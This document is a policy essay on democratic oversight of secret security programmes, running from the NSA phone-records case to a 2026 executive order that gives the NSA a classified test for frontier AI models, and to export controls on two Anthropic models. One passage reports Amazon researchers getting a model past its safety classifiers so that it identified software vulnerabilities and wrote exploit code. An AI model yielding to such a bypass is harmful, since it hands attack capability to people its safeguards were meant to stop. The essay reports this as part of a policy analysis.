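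Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, 2015. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request only those connected to a specific search term. The act also required the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release, and required the court to appoint independent lawyers in cases that raise new legal questions unless it finds that inappropriate. Bulk collection ended that November, after a six-month transition. The narrower replacement cost about $100 million over four years and produced one significant investigation, and the NSA shut it down in 2019.

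### Failed oversight or late oversight

| Question | Before June 2013 | After June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | Surveillance-court judges, under a secret reading of section 215 | The same judges, until Congress changed the section |
| What does the body publish? | Nothing about the programme | Court orders and opinions, and the Board's report |
| Who may comment beforehand? | Government lawyers | Anyone could write to the Board; independent lawyers may address the court since 2015 |
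| What do legislators learn, and when? | Four committees had briefings; others could read a paper, if invited | All of them, from the press and then in hearings |
| Who can review the decision? | The surveillance court | The Board and ordinary federal courts too |
| What can force a change? | An order from the surveillance court | A statute, with a court ruling and an expiry date behind it |

Defenders of the system can point out that members of Congress and judges appointed by presidents of both parties knew of the programme and mostly accepted it, perhaps because they thought it worth having. On this view, the system worked as Congress designed it, and the 2009 order shows that the judges did not approve requests automatically. But the overseers could not start a public debate, because the rules that gave them access to the programme also required them to keep it secret. That is a failure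 of democratic accountability, even if every briefing took place on time.

A more favourable interpretation is that oversight worked, but late. Within two years of the leak, a board, an appeals court and Congress had all acted against the programme. Officials had to stop something they wanted to continue, which is strong evidence against the claim that routine security work escapes democratic debate altogether. But the overseers' formal powers had changed little between 2011 and 2015, and the main difference was that the public now knew about the programme.

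The expiry date shows this best. Congress could have refused to renew the power in 2010 and 2011, but it renewed it when many members did not know what it permitted. In 2015 the expiry date forced a real decision. Expiry dates remedy routine securitization well only if the people voting know what is about to expire. On the kinder reading, American oversight still depended on Snowden's leak, as the German reforms did.

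### Journalists and litigants as overseers

In *Towards democratic intelligence oversight*, Kniep, Ewert and colleagues (2023) start from that dependence. They argue that scholars have mistaken official bodies for the whole of oversight. Journalists, whistleblowers, campaigners and people who sue have often held agencies to account, and governments have created official bodies in response to the scandals these people set off. In their account, those bodies then come to see guarding secrets as part of the job and treat harsher critics as illegitimate. In more than a dozen interviews, intelligence scholars told them that Snowden had endangered national security or should have used official channels. Kniep and colleagues find this inconsistent, because the same scholars say that official oversight depends largely on the overseers' character, yet refuse to trust a whistleblower's.

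Their most persuasive case is the lawsuit that led to a German court's 2020 ruling on foreign surveillance. Reporters Without Borders had already lost a suit in 2015 because, as a German organisation, it could not show that the surveillance affected it. In 2017 it sued again with another campaign group and six investigative journalists from several countries. They argued that the constitution still binds German officials when they spy on foreigners abroad, whom parliamentary overseers had mostly ignored. Former intelligence officers publicly dismissed the claimants as fools. The Constitutional Court agreed with the claimants on the principle and required a quasi-judicial body to approve surveillance of journalists and lawyers abroad, but it let the government protect foreigners less than Germans.

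In that case outsiders found a gap that the official overseers had left and got a court to close part of it. Still, Kniep and colleagues chose cases in which people had already mobilised, so their article can't show how often secret programmes go unchallenged. They also quote the historian Richard Aldrich's objection that activists and media groups "have no democratic mandate". That objection has some force against a journalist who decides which secrets to print, but much less against a litigant, who can only ask a judge to apply a law that parliament passed. In Bovens's terms, neither the journalist nor the litigant is usually a forum with power over an agency. They bring facts to the courts and committees that do have that power, so they cannot replace those bodies if oversight there weakens.

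### The overseers in 2025 and 2026

Several of them have weakened. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Board's three Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, who had served in the Justice Department during his first term. Travis LeBlanc, one of the three, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that under the statute the Board needs at least three members to conduct business.

LeBlanc and another dismissed member, Edward Felten, sued. According to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), Judge Walton, who had rebuked the NSA in 2009, ruled in May that the dismissals were illegal. A D.C. Circuit panel suspended the ruling on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court later put the case on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, about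 a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) summarises the ruling as barring Congress from restricting the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies. The majority reasoned that the trade commission "unquestionably exercises executive power". The Board's defenders can still argue that its role is different, because it investigates and reports but does not enforce anything. In November, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) was still urging the appeals court to protect the Board. If the Board loses, future members will know that a president can dismiss them for a finding like the one in 2014.

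The Board's staff still publish reports, under rules that the full Board adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. One of these, in April 2026, supported Section 702, which lets the government monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants and, in doing so, collect some of their communications with Americans. Senator Wyden said Williams had "just put out a report" calling for more warrantless spying on Americans, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a later, more critical report, which concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on where resources went. But the Board no longer has the disagreement among members of different parties that gave the 2014 report much of its authority. The Board had also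 lost its quorum in 2017, and members had to rush to finish classified reports before colleagues left, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. They included Robert Storch of the defence department, who had earlier been the NSA's inspector general. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The intelligence committees and the surveillance court keep their full powers, but the overseers who could investigate a programme on their own initiative and publish some of their findings are weaker than they were in 2013.

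### When the agencies' own tools are opaque

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, published *The Double Black Box* in 2025. Secrecy already makes national security decisions hard for citizens to scrutinise, so they rely on what Deeks calls secrecy surrogates, chiefly Congress, the courts, agency lawyers and inspectors general, to check those decisions. Agencies now use AI systems for tasks such as finding possible targets in drone footage, and even a system's programmers often can't explain how it reached a result. Deeks concludes, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, that the surrogates will find it harder to check decisions that rely on AI and that the officials who make them won't fully understand them either.

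*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from the book, describes the consequences. Lawyers can't easily tell whether a contractor trained a system on data that the government obtained unlawfully. Influence shifts to engineers, who often lack legal training but build judgements about priorities into the software. When something goes wrong, the blame could fall on the developer, the people who trained the system or the officer who followed its advice. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability", because secrecy already makes it hard to learn which agency acted.

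Deeks wants Congress to pass a law for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert-action statute, with duties to report to the committees. In a largely favourable review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) cautions that this would be difficult in practice. Covert-action reports deal with separate operations, while an AI system may run in the background all day, so Congress would have to decide which of the system's outputs count as events. Patel also points out that the surveillance court's declassified opinions let the public judge programmes that agencies had long hidden. This suggests that agencies could disclose more about their AI too, which is a fair inference from the phone-records case.

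The argument so far concerns agencies that use AI in their own work. Part of it does not apply to an agency that judges a commercial model, because officials can explain their decision in ordinary language. They can say, for example, which tasks they set, how many the model completed and what threshold they had chosen. The model's opacity makes the score harder to interpret, but it doesn't prevent officials from explaining the decision. The full argument would apply only if the agency used AI to write or grade the tests and could not explain the results.

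Deeks's point about engineers applies better here. Whoever chooses the tasks and the threshold decides how much danger is acceptable, and a legislator without technical staff would be as stuck as Rockefeller was in 2003. The phone-records programme had the same problem without AI. After the 2009 breach, the NSA admitted that no single person had understood the whole technical system. A database of calls is simple compared with a frontier model, so secrecy and divided knowledge can prevent effective oversight even when the technology could in principle be explained.

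The role of private companies is the hardest part of the NSA case to apply to AI. Deeks counts technology firms among the possible checks on agencies, but Patel doubts that they will act as one, partly because they are pushing for the government to adopt more AI. The phone companies' record supports Patel's view, since none had challenged a bulk order in the surveillance court by August 2013. An AI developer has more reason to challenge officials, at least when they keep its model off the market. If officials wrongly clear a dangerous model, independent researchers can find the mistake by testing it once it is on sale, whereas nobody outside government could examine the NSA's database.

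## The June 2026 order that gave the NSA a secret test for AI models

Before June 2026, the main federal tester of frontier models was CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI could not compel companies to do anything, and it tested models with their developers' agreement. In early May 2026, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing in an updated form.

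Much of this testing was already secret. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that it would take place in classified environments. CAISI would also examine versions of the models with weakened or missing safeguards, which shows what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then but had published only a few. Two of these, from September 2025 and May 2026, covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the centre had also published tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The public record was thin. It was probably also somewhat lopsided, because a foreign rival's weaknesses are easier to publish than those of a company whose cooperation the tester depends on. CAISI did ask the public for comments on how to deploy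 AI agents securely, but no one later asked for comments on the NSA's test.

The centre also had unstable leadership and a small budget, which anyone who wanted to move its work to a larger agency could cite. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the director's job after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News.

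### Three hours before the ceremony

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. By May, White House staff had drafted an order that would have the NSA run a classified test and let developers give the government up to 90 days of early access to their strongest models.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how that draft failed. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on May 21, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had called President Trump that morning without the knowledge of the officials preparing the ceremony. Sacks reportedly told him that parts of the industry feared voluntary reviews would turn into licensing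 and slow American companies down. Officials had already rewritten the draft to rule out mandatory licensing, but according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, Sacks still thought the reviews might become mandatory.

Trump signed a new version twelve days later, with a 30-day window. In Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Sacks calls the cut a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. The law firm Jones Walker thought the administration's readiness to give up two-thirds of the window suggested that objectors saw it as harmful to competitiveness and not as a safeguard. They may have, but a shorter window can still be useful. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model to a small group on June 26, and the government cleared it for general release within two weeks.

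Frazier and Rozenshtein show how easily a private objection could stop the order, though they rely partly on unnamed officials and do not show that any company made the decisive call. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the right had written to the president asking for mandatory testing, which they did not get. Under notice and comment, officials would have had to put both positions on a public record and explain their choice. People outside the government could read the May draft only because somebody leaked it. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the whole text.

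### What a developer can refuse

Section 3(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives officials 60 days to build a classified "benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence officials. NIST, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the test but is not named among those the director must consult on the determination.

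The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. Grammatically it refers to the threshold, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini takes it to include the decision on each model. That seems the only workable reading, since the order names nobody else to make that decision. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, read the phrase as also letting the NSA director decide who sees the assessments. A public comment period would very likely have exposed the ambiguity, because the sentence determines which official Congress should question.

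Under the voluntary provisions in Section 3(b), developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give it access for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to those partners, not before release to the public, as much of the press reported. The order does not define a trusted partner. It also sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so a developer and the government could in theory agree to restrict a model to them indefinitely.

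Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it leaves officials' other powers unaffected. Wilson Sonsini noted that the disclaimer does not cover export controls and thought a designated model would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used export controls in a dispute that led to two Anthropic models going offline.

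Section 5(c), which rules out enforceable rights, also covers the promises made to developers. If officials kept a model for 40 days or handled trade secrets carelessly, the company would need a contract or a separate statute to sue. The APA might not help much, because courts hear APA claims only against final decisions with legal consequences. The voluntary design makes the label harder to challenge, since the government could argue that a label that formally obliges nobody to do anything has no legal consequences.

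| Step | Can the developer refuse? | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a model in development is covered | Yes | How soon officials must answer |
| The NSA's assessment and label | No | What counts as an advanced cyber capability |
| Not being told the result | No | When sharing is "appropriate" |
| Giving access before release | Yes | What happens to the government's access after 30 days |
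| Choosing trusted partners | Yes | Who qualifies, and for how long |
| Export controls and other powers outside the order | No | Whether the label makes them more likely |

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, summed up the second row in a post that Breaking Defense quotes: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But a company that declines the program can probably avoid the label until it releases its model. The NSA cannot test a model it does not have, and Wilson Sonsini observes that the order does not explain how the government would obtain one from an unwilling developer. After release, the NSA can get access as any customer does and can label the model without telling its developer.

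The test in Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, although the debate inside the government also included fears that models could help someone build a biological weapon. CAISI's agreements covered national security risks more broadly. The order does not assign anyone to take over the non-cyber part of that work if CAISI's role shrinks.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources described the instruction as a pause while the government carried out the order, and named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind it. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.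 Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The order does not require this pause. Section 3(a) classifies a new benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and does not mention CAISI or any earlier test. An unpublished instruction extended the secrecy from that one test to CAISI, which had been publishing some of its work. The pause had no announced end, and CAISI was still not publishing in November.

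In a letter dated June 26, Senator Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that its reports on security holes in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

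Budd's letter is evidence of what legislators learn and when. AP's story on ABC News dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd had already written 17 days after the Journal's report. He referred to "reports" of the instruction and cited the Journal's article as his source. Budd, who belongs to the president's party and broadly supported the order, had apparently learned of a change at a federal agency from a newspaper, as the strong version of the claim about routine security work predicts.

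The White House's control over CAISI seems to predate the order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, which would be around April. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the same two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce.

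The informal reporting line that AP described in November fits this closely. The Information's sources were unnamed, like AP's, but they included a senior Commerce official and a current White House official who defended the plan, so the change in reporting lines looks well supported. Its exact form is less certain, because "informally" suggests that no order or memorandum sets it out. Under this arrangement, Cairncross would help manage the civilian tester he had helped to silence, while also advising the NSA director on the threshold.

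Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced an example. But over the summer, CAISI's parent department deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026). Although the change was prompted by something unrelated to AI, it removed a formal protection that CAISI scientists could have cited if someone asked them to soften a conclusion.

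### An unclassified framework that nobody may read

The voluntary framework was due on August 1. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Politico. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, drawing on the same reporting, adds that the White House agreed to the three companies' request that developers remain free to compare versions of a model (A/B testing) during development without government interference. This is much firmer evidence of company influence than the telephone call in May. Section 3(b) of the order provided for such influence by directing officials to design the framework "with AI developers", and it mentions no other outsiders.

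On August 3, the White House said that the framework was complete. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark, and that the threshold is also secret, but that the order does not classify the framework. An official responded that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, staff reviewed the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

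Only some companies saw the framework in advance. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that uninvited developers would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' worry that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that open-source model developers had largely missed the preview, and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the text published.

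The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. This is reasonable for early access, because Chinese developers would be unlikely to offer it, and the NSA can download and test an open model without asking. But the exclusion also means the government's main scheme for reviewing dangerous models omits the kind that nobody can withdraw after release.

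Five Democratic senators also asked for the rules, sending the administration nine questions on August 3 in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked which officials make the decisions and under what law, whether independent experts can help with the benchmark, and how a company can submit evidence or appeal. One question concerned changes to a model that officials request informally, perhaps when an export control is in force or possible, and how the government records such requests. The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Two days later Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Treasury secretary about unreleased models, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

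One of the five Democrats was Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) said that "basic questions" surrounded the order's implementation. The five ask in their letter who is responsible for evaluating models and making decisions, and it is hard to see why Warner would have signed it if a secret briefing had settled that. He may still have known more than he could say and signed to get a public answer.

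The senators' deadline passed in early September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the framework's text was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) wrote the same in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13. Conner's unknowns included which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments. The lawsuit over the framework had not produced the text by the end of October either.

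The public therefore has the order, the date officials finished the framework, and a partial list of the companies that have seen it. It knows about the exclusion of open models and the concession on A/B testing only from press reports. The threshold, the trusted partners and the names of any designated models remain secret. Little has changed since August, except that a court may eventually order the release of some of the records.

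### The NSA as examiner and customer

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on a government system, or testing a model before release. Kosiba did not name any companies or confirm that the early-access scheme had begun.

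The NSA wants these models for its own work. A June directive told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already using a version of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

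This gives the agency two interests in the same product. It judges whether a model is a dangerously good hacking tool, and it also wants a good hacking tool for itself, preferably before its adversaries have one. Using a model probably makes the NSA better at examining it. But being a customer might also tempt officials to keep a strong model among trusted partners for longer than safety requires, or to go easy on a developer whose cooperation they need. Nobody outside the government has shown that either has happened. A civilian tester has less of this conflict because it doesn't break into foreign networks. Ordinary regulators try to avoid the conflict by separating the people who buy a product from those who certify it, but the order doesn't separate them.

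### The case for a classified test

The NSA knows more about real cyber attacks than any civilian agency, and much of what it knows comes from sources it cannot reveal. A benchmark built from public material would measure how well models carry out past attacks. With secret intelligence, the NSA can test whether a model could carry out an operation that a foreign service is preparing now. Budd accepted this while defending CAISI. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted that CAISI had the staff to review every model in the queue, citing a recent three-month period in which developers released six.

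Publishing details of the test could also do harm. Campus Technology, which otherwise criticizes the secrecy, accepts that detailed offensive benchmarks could guide attackers. If the threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it. And if officials announced that a particular model had crossed it, they would tell hostile intelligence services which weights to steal.

The order is also voluntary. Secret law is objectionable mainly because people can be penalized under rules they could not read, and the order imposes no penalty. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the May draft was about as modest as a serious response could be, and worth accepting despite its drawbacks, including a secret benchmark that could help officials favor particular companies. They expected that without an order the government would get access anyway, through private channels and on terms that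 changed from case to case. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". An order that names the responsible official improves on that.

The last argument is that when a decision about dangerous models involves a choice between safety, speed and competition with China, an elected leader has a better claim to make it than a technical office does. Voters elected the president, who appoints the defence secretary and the NSA director and can dismiss either of them, while the scientists at CAISI are unelected. On this view, moving CAISI's managers closer to the White House strengthens accountability because voters will know whom to blame.

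These arguments support keeping the test tasks secret and giving the NSA a large part in writing them, but not the rest of the secrecy. The administration did not classify the framework, so it can hardly claim that publishing it would endanger the country. The roadmap argument also doesn't fit CAISI's reports on DeepSeek. A report that a foreign model is easy to hijack mostly helps people who might otherwise install it, but a report on how well a model attacks others may help attackers. Officials could have kept publishing reports on how easily models are hijacked while withholding those on how well they attack.

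Even the designations may be less sensitive than they seem, because developers often advertise what their models can do. Anthropic said publicly that Mythos could find flaws faster than defenders could fix them, months before the NSA had a threshold. If a developer has already announced such a capability, a one-line notice that the model is covered gives a foreign spy very little new information.

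The argument from election also depends on voters knowing enough to judge. They can blame a president for a disaster, but they cannot reward or punish him for a threshold they have never seen. Trump cannot run for president again, so voters could hold only his party responsible at the polls. Elections do check the general direction of policy, but they are a poor way to check whether officials treated two similar models alike.

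### A label that nobody can contest

Critics from quite different political positions object to the test's secrecy. Koopman, who opposes burdensome regulation, complains that the NSA applies the label through a test "you can't see or contest". Wilson Sonsini, which advises companies on the law, similarly finds that developers have little basis for an objection, because the standard is undefined, the record is classified and there is no deadline for an answer. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) adds that outsiders will not learn the reasoning behind any outcome. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* noted that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so even the people who built a model may not hear why it received the label.

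How much this matters depends on what the label leads to. If it leads only to an invitation to share a model early, a wrong label does a company little harm beyond embarrassment and perhaps a few meetings. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the consequences are now much larger. Apart from the Anthropic export controls, its main evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned an open launch on June 26 but limited it to a small group, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was "at the request of the US government". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. OpenAI had waited for permission it did not legally need, as it would have done under a licensing system.

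The phrase "de facto licensing" fits that episode well. It is harder to tell whether it fits the whole system, because the evidence comes from two companies in one month, before officials had finished the framework. OpenAI may also have thought the request was sensible. But companies had seen what happened to Anthropic, and Campus Technology lists other ways the government can apply pressure, such as contracts and research funding, so a developer deciding whether to cooperate would be unwise to consider only the text of section 3(c).

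The Center also imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee a new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", and withholds it from the Democrats. There is no sign of anything like this, and it reads like a worst case chosen for effect. But it does show that the arguments for secrecy don't apply to the choice of who gets early access. Publishing a list of those organisations would reveal nothing about how to hack a computer, and it would let their rivals complain of favouritism.

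Most of these critics worry that the government will be too strict with companies or favor some over others, and say less about dangerous models that the benchmark might miss. CAISI published few reports, but independent researchers could check their own results against them. Researchers will not be able to do that with a classified assessment unless officials decide that sharing it with them is "appropriate", and officials have not said when it would be.

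### Before and after the order

| Question | Before June 2026 | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | CAISI tested models under voluntary agreements and designated nothing | The NSA director designates models, under an order that cites no particular statute |
| What does the body publish? | A few evaluations, but not the test results for most models | The order; no criteria, framework, results or reasons |
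| Who may comment beforehand? | Anyone, on some guidance; only developers, on their agreements | Three developers on the draft framework; other invited companies saw it once it was finished |
| What do legislators learn, and when? | What CAISI published, and what they asked for | Much of it from the press, as their letters of June and August suggest |
| Who can review the decision? | Auditors and Commerce's inspector general, though there was little to review | Intelligence committees and inspectors, in secret; courts only under some other law |
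| What can force a change? | Congress, through the budget; a developer, by leaving | The president; Congress, by statute or through the budget |

CAISI, shown in the first column, kept most of its results to itself and consulted the public only on side issues. That mattered less then because CAISI gave advice and made no formal decision about any company. The order created such a decision, the label, but no public body to which the NSA director must explain it. The government's AI testing now needs more accountability than it did in May, but the government publishes less about it.

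The order is a declared measure of the kind the older theory of securitization describes, but the changes at CAISI fit Huysmans's account much better. Officials used an unpublished instruction to end publication and an informal request to change the reporting lines. Reporters revealed both. No one had to defend either change beforehand, and Congress had no vote on them.

Those quieter changes may also outlast Order 14409. A future president could revoke the order in a day, but rebuilding a civilian testing centre would take much longer if its managers had moved to the White House and its scientists had left.

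## The June 2026 letter that took two Anthropic models offline

Order 14409 made early access to new AI models voluntary. On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a private letter under export-control law to require a licence for two models that Anthropic had just released. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide that night. Lutnick withdrew the controls 18 days later, before any court had ruled on them.

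### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyber attack. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

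Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks defended the administration in harsher terms, claiming that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

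Anthropic gave a very different account that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same weaknesses. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, complained that nothing on the public record showed which side was right.

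The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

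Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because he named a risk without giving the facts behind it.

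A second letter, on June 26, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The letter also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

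### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement can take effect as soon as the company receives the letter, and the ECRA exemption means officials don't need to issue a draft or hold a comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers who may be working on weapons of mass destruction, and they often precede a broader public rule.

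Lutnick's letter applied to everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, whatever their country or purpose. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI controls under President Biden, recalled in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that his colleagues had generally exempted foreign nationals inside the United States from controls on emerging technology because of the cost to American business.

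The letter also blocked models that customers already had, which the research firm Gartner called a first for any government, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Stopping a chip shipment leaves the buyer no worse off than before, but this letter took away something that companies had built products on. It also singled out Anthropic, although rivals sold models with similar abilities. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

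Imposing such a requirement is easier than getting a licence under it. Lutnick could send the letter on his own, but the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. Under the regulation he cited, officials also presume they will refuse an application. Anthropic was able to bring its models back online because Lutnick narrowed the requirement and then dropped it.

### Two legal grounds

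The regulation is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also names agencies, such as the GRU, Russia's military-intelligence service.

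Commerce could make a decent argument from this text, because the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales. A GRU officer could open an account from Vienna under a false name, and Anthropic had admitted it could not verify nationality, so a licence requirement limited to Russia and China would stop only users who told the truth. Mayer Brown called the worldwide requirement unprecedented but accepted that the public record gave some factual support for the finding of risk.

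But that reasoning would let Commerce control almost any useful online service in any country, which would make the list of countries pointless. It also can't explain the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, since the company knows who they are. Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

His other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA about emerging technologies. It gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control, so Congress expected officials to use letters. But the same sentence limits these controls to technology that the government has identified under subsection (a). Several departments must take part in identifying it, and the process must "include a notice and comment period".

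The government might reply that it already asked for public comment in November 2018, when BIS published a long list of candidate technologies that included AI. That argument is weak, since the list named broad fields and appeared four years before ChatGPT. If the 2018 request counts, Commerce could restrict nearly any AI product by letter without asking the public again.

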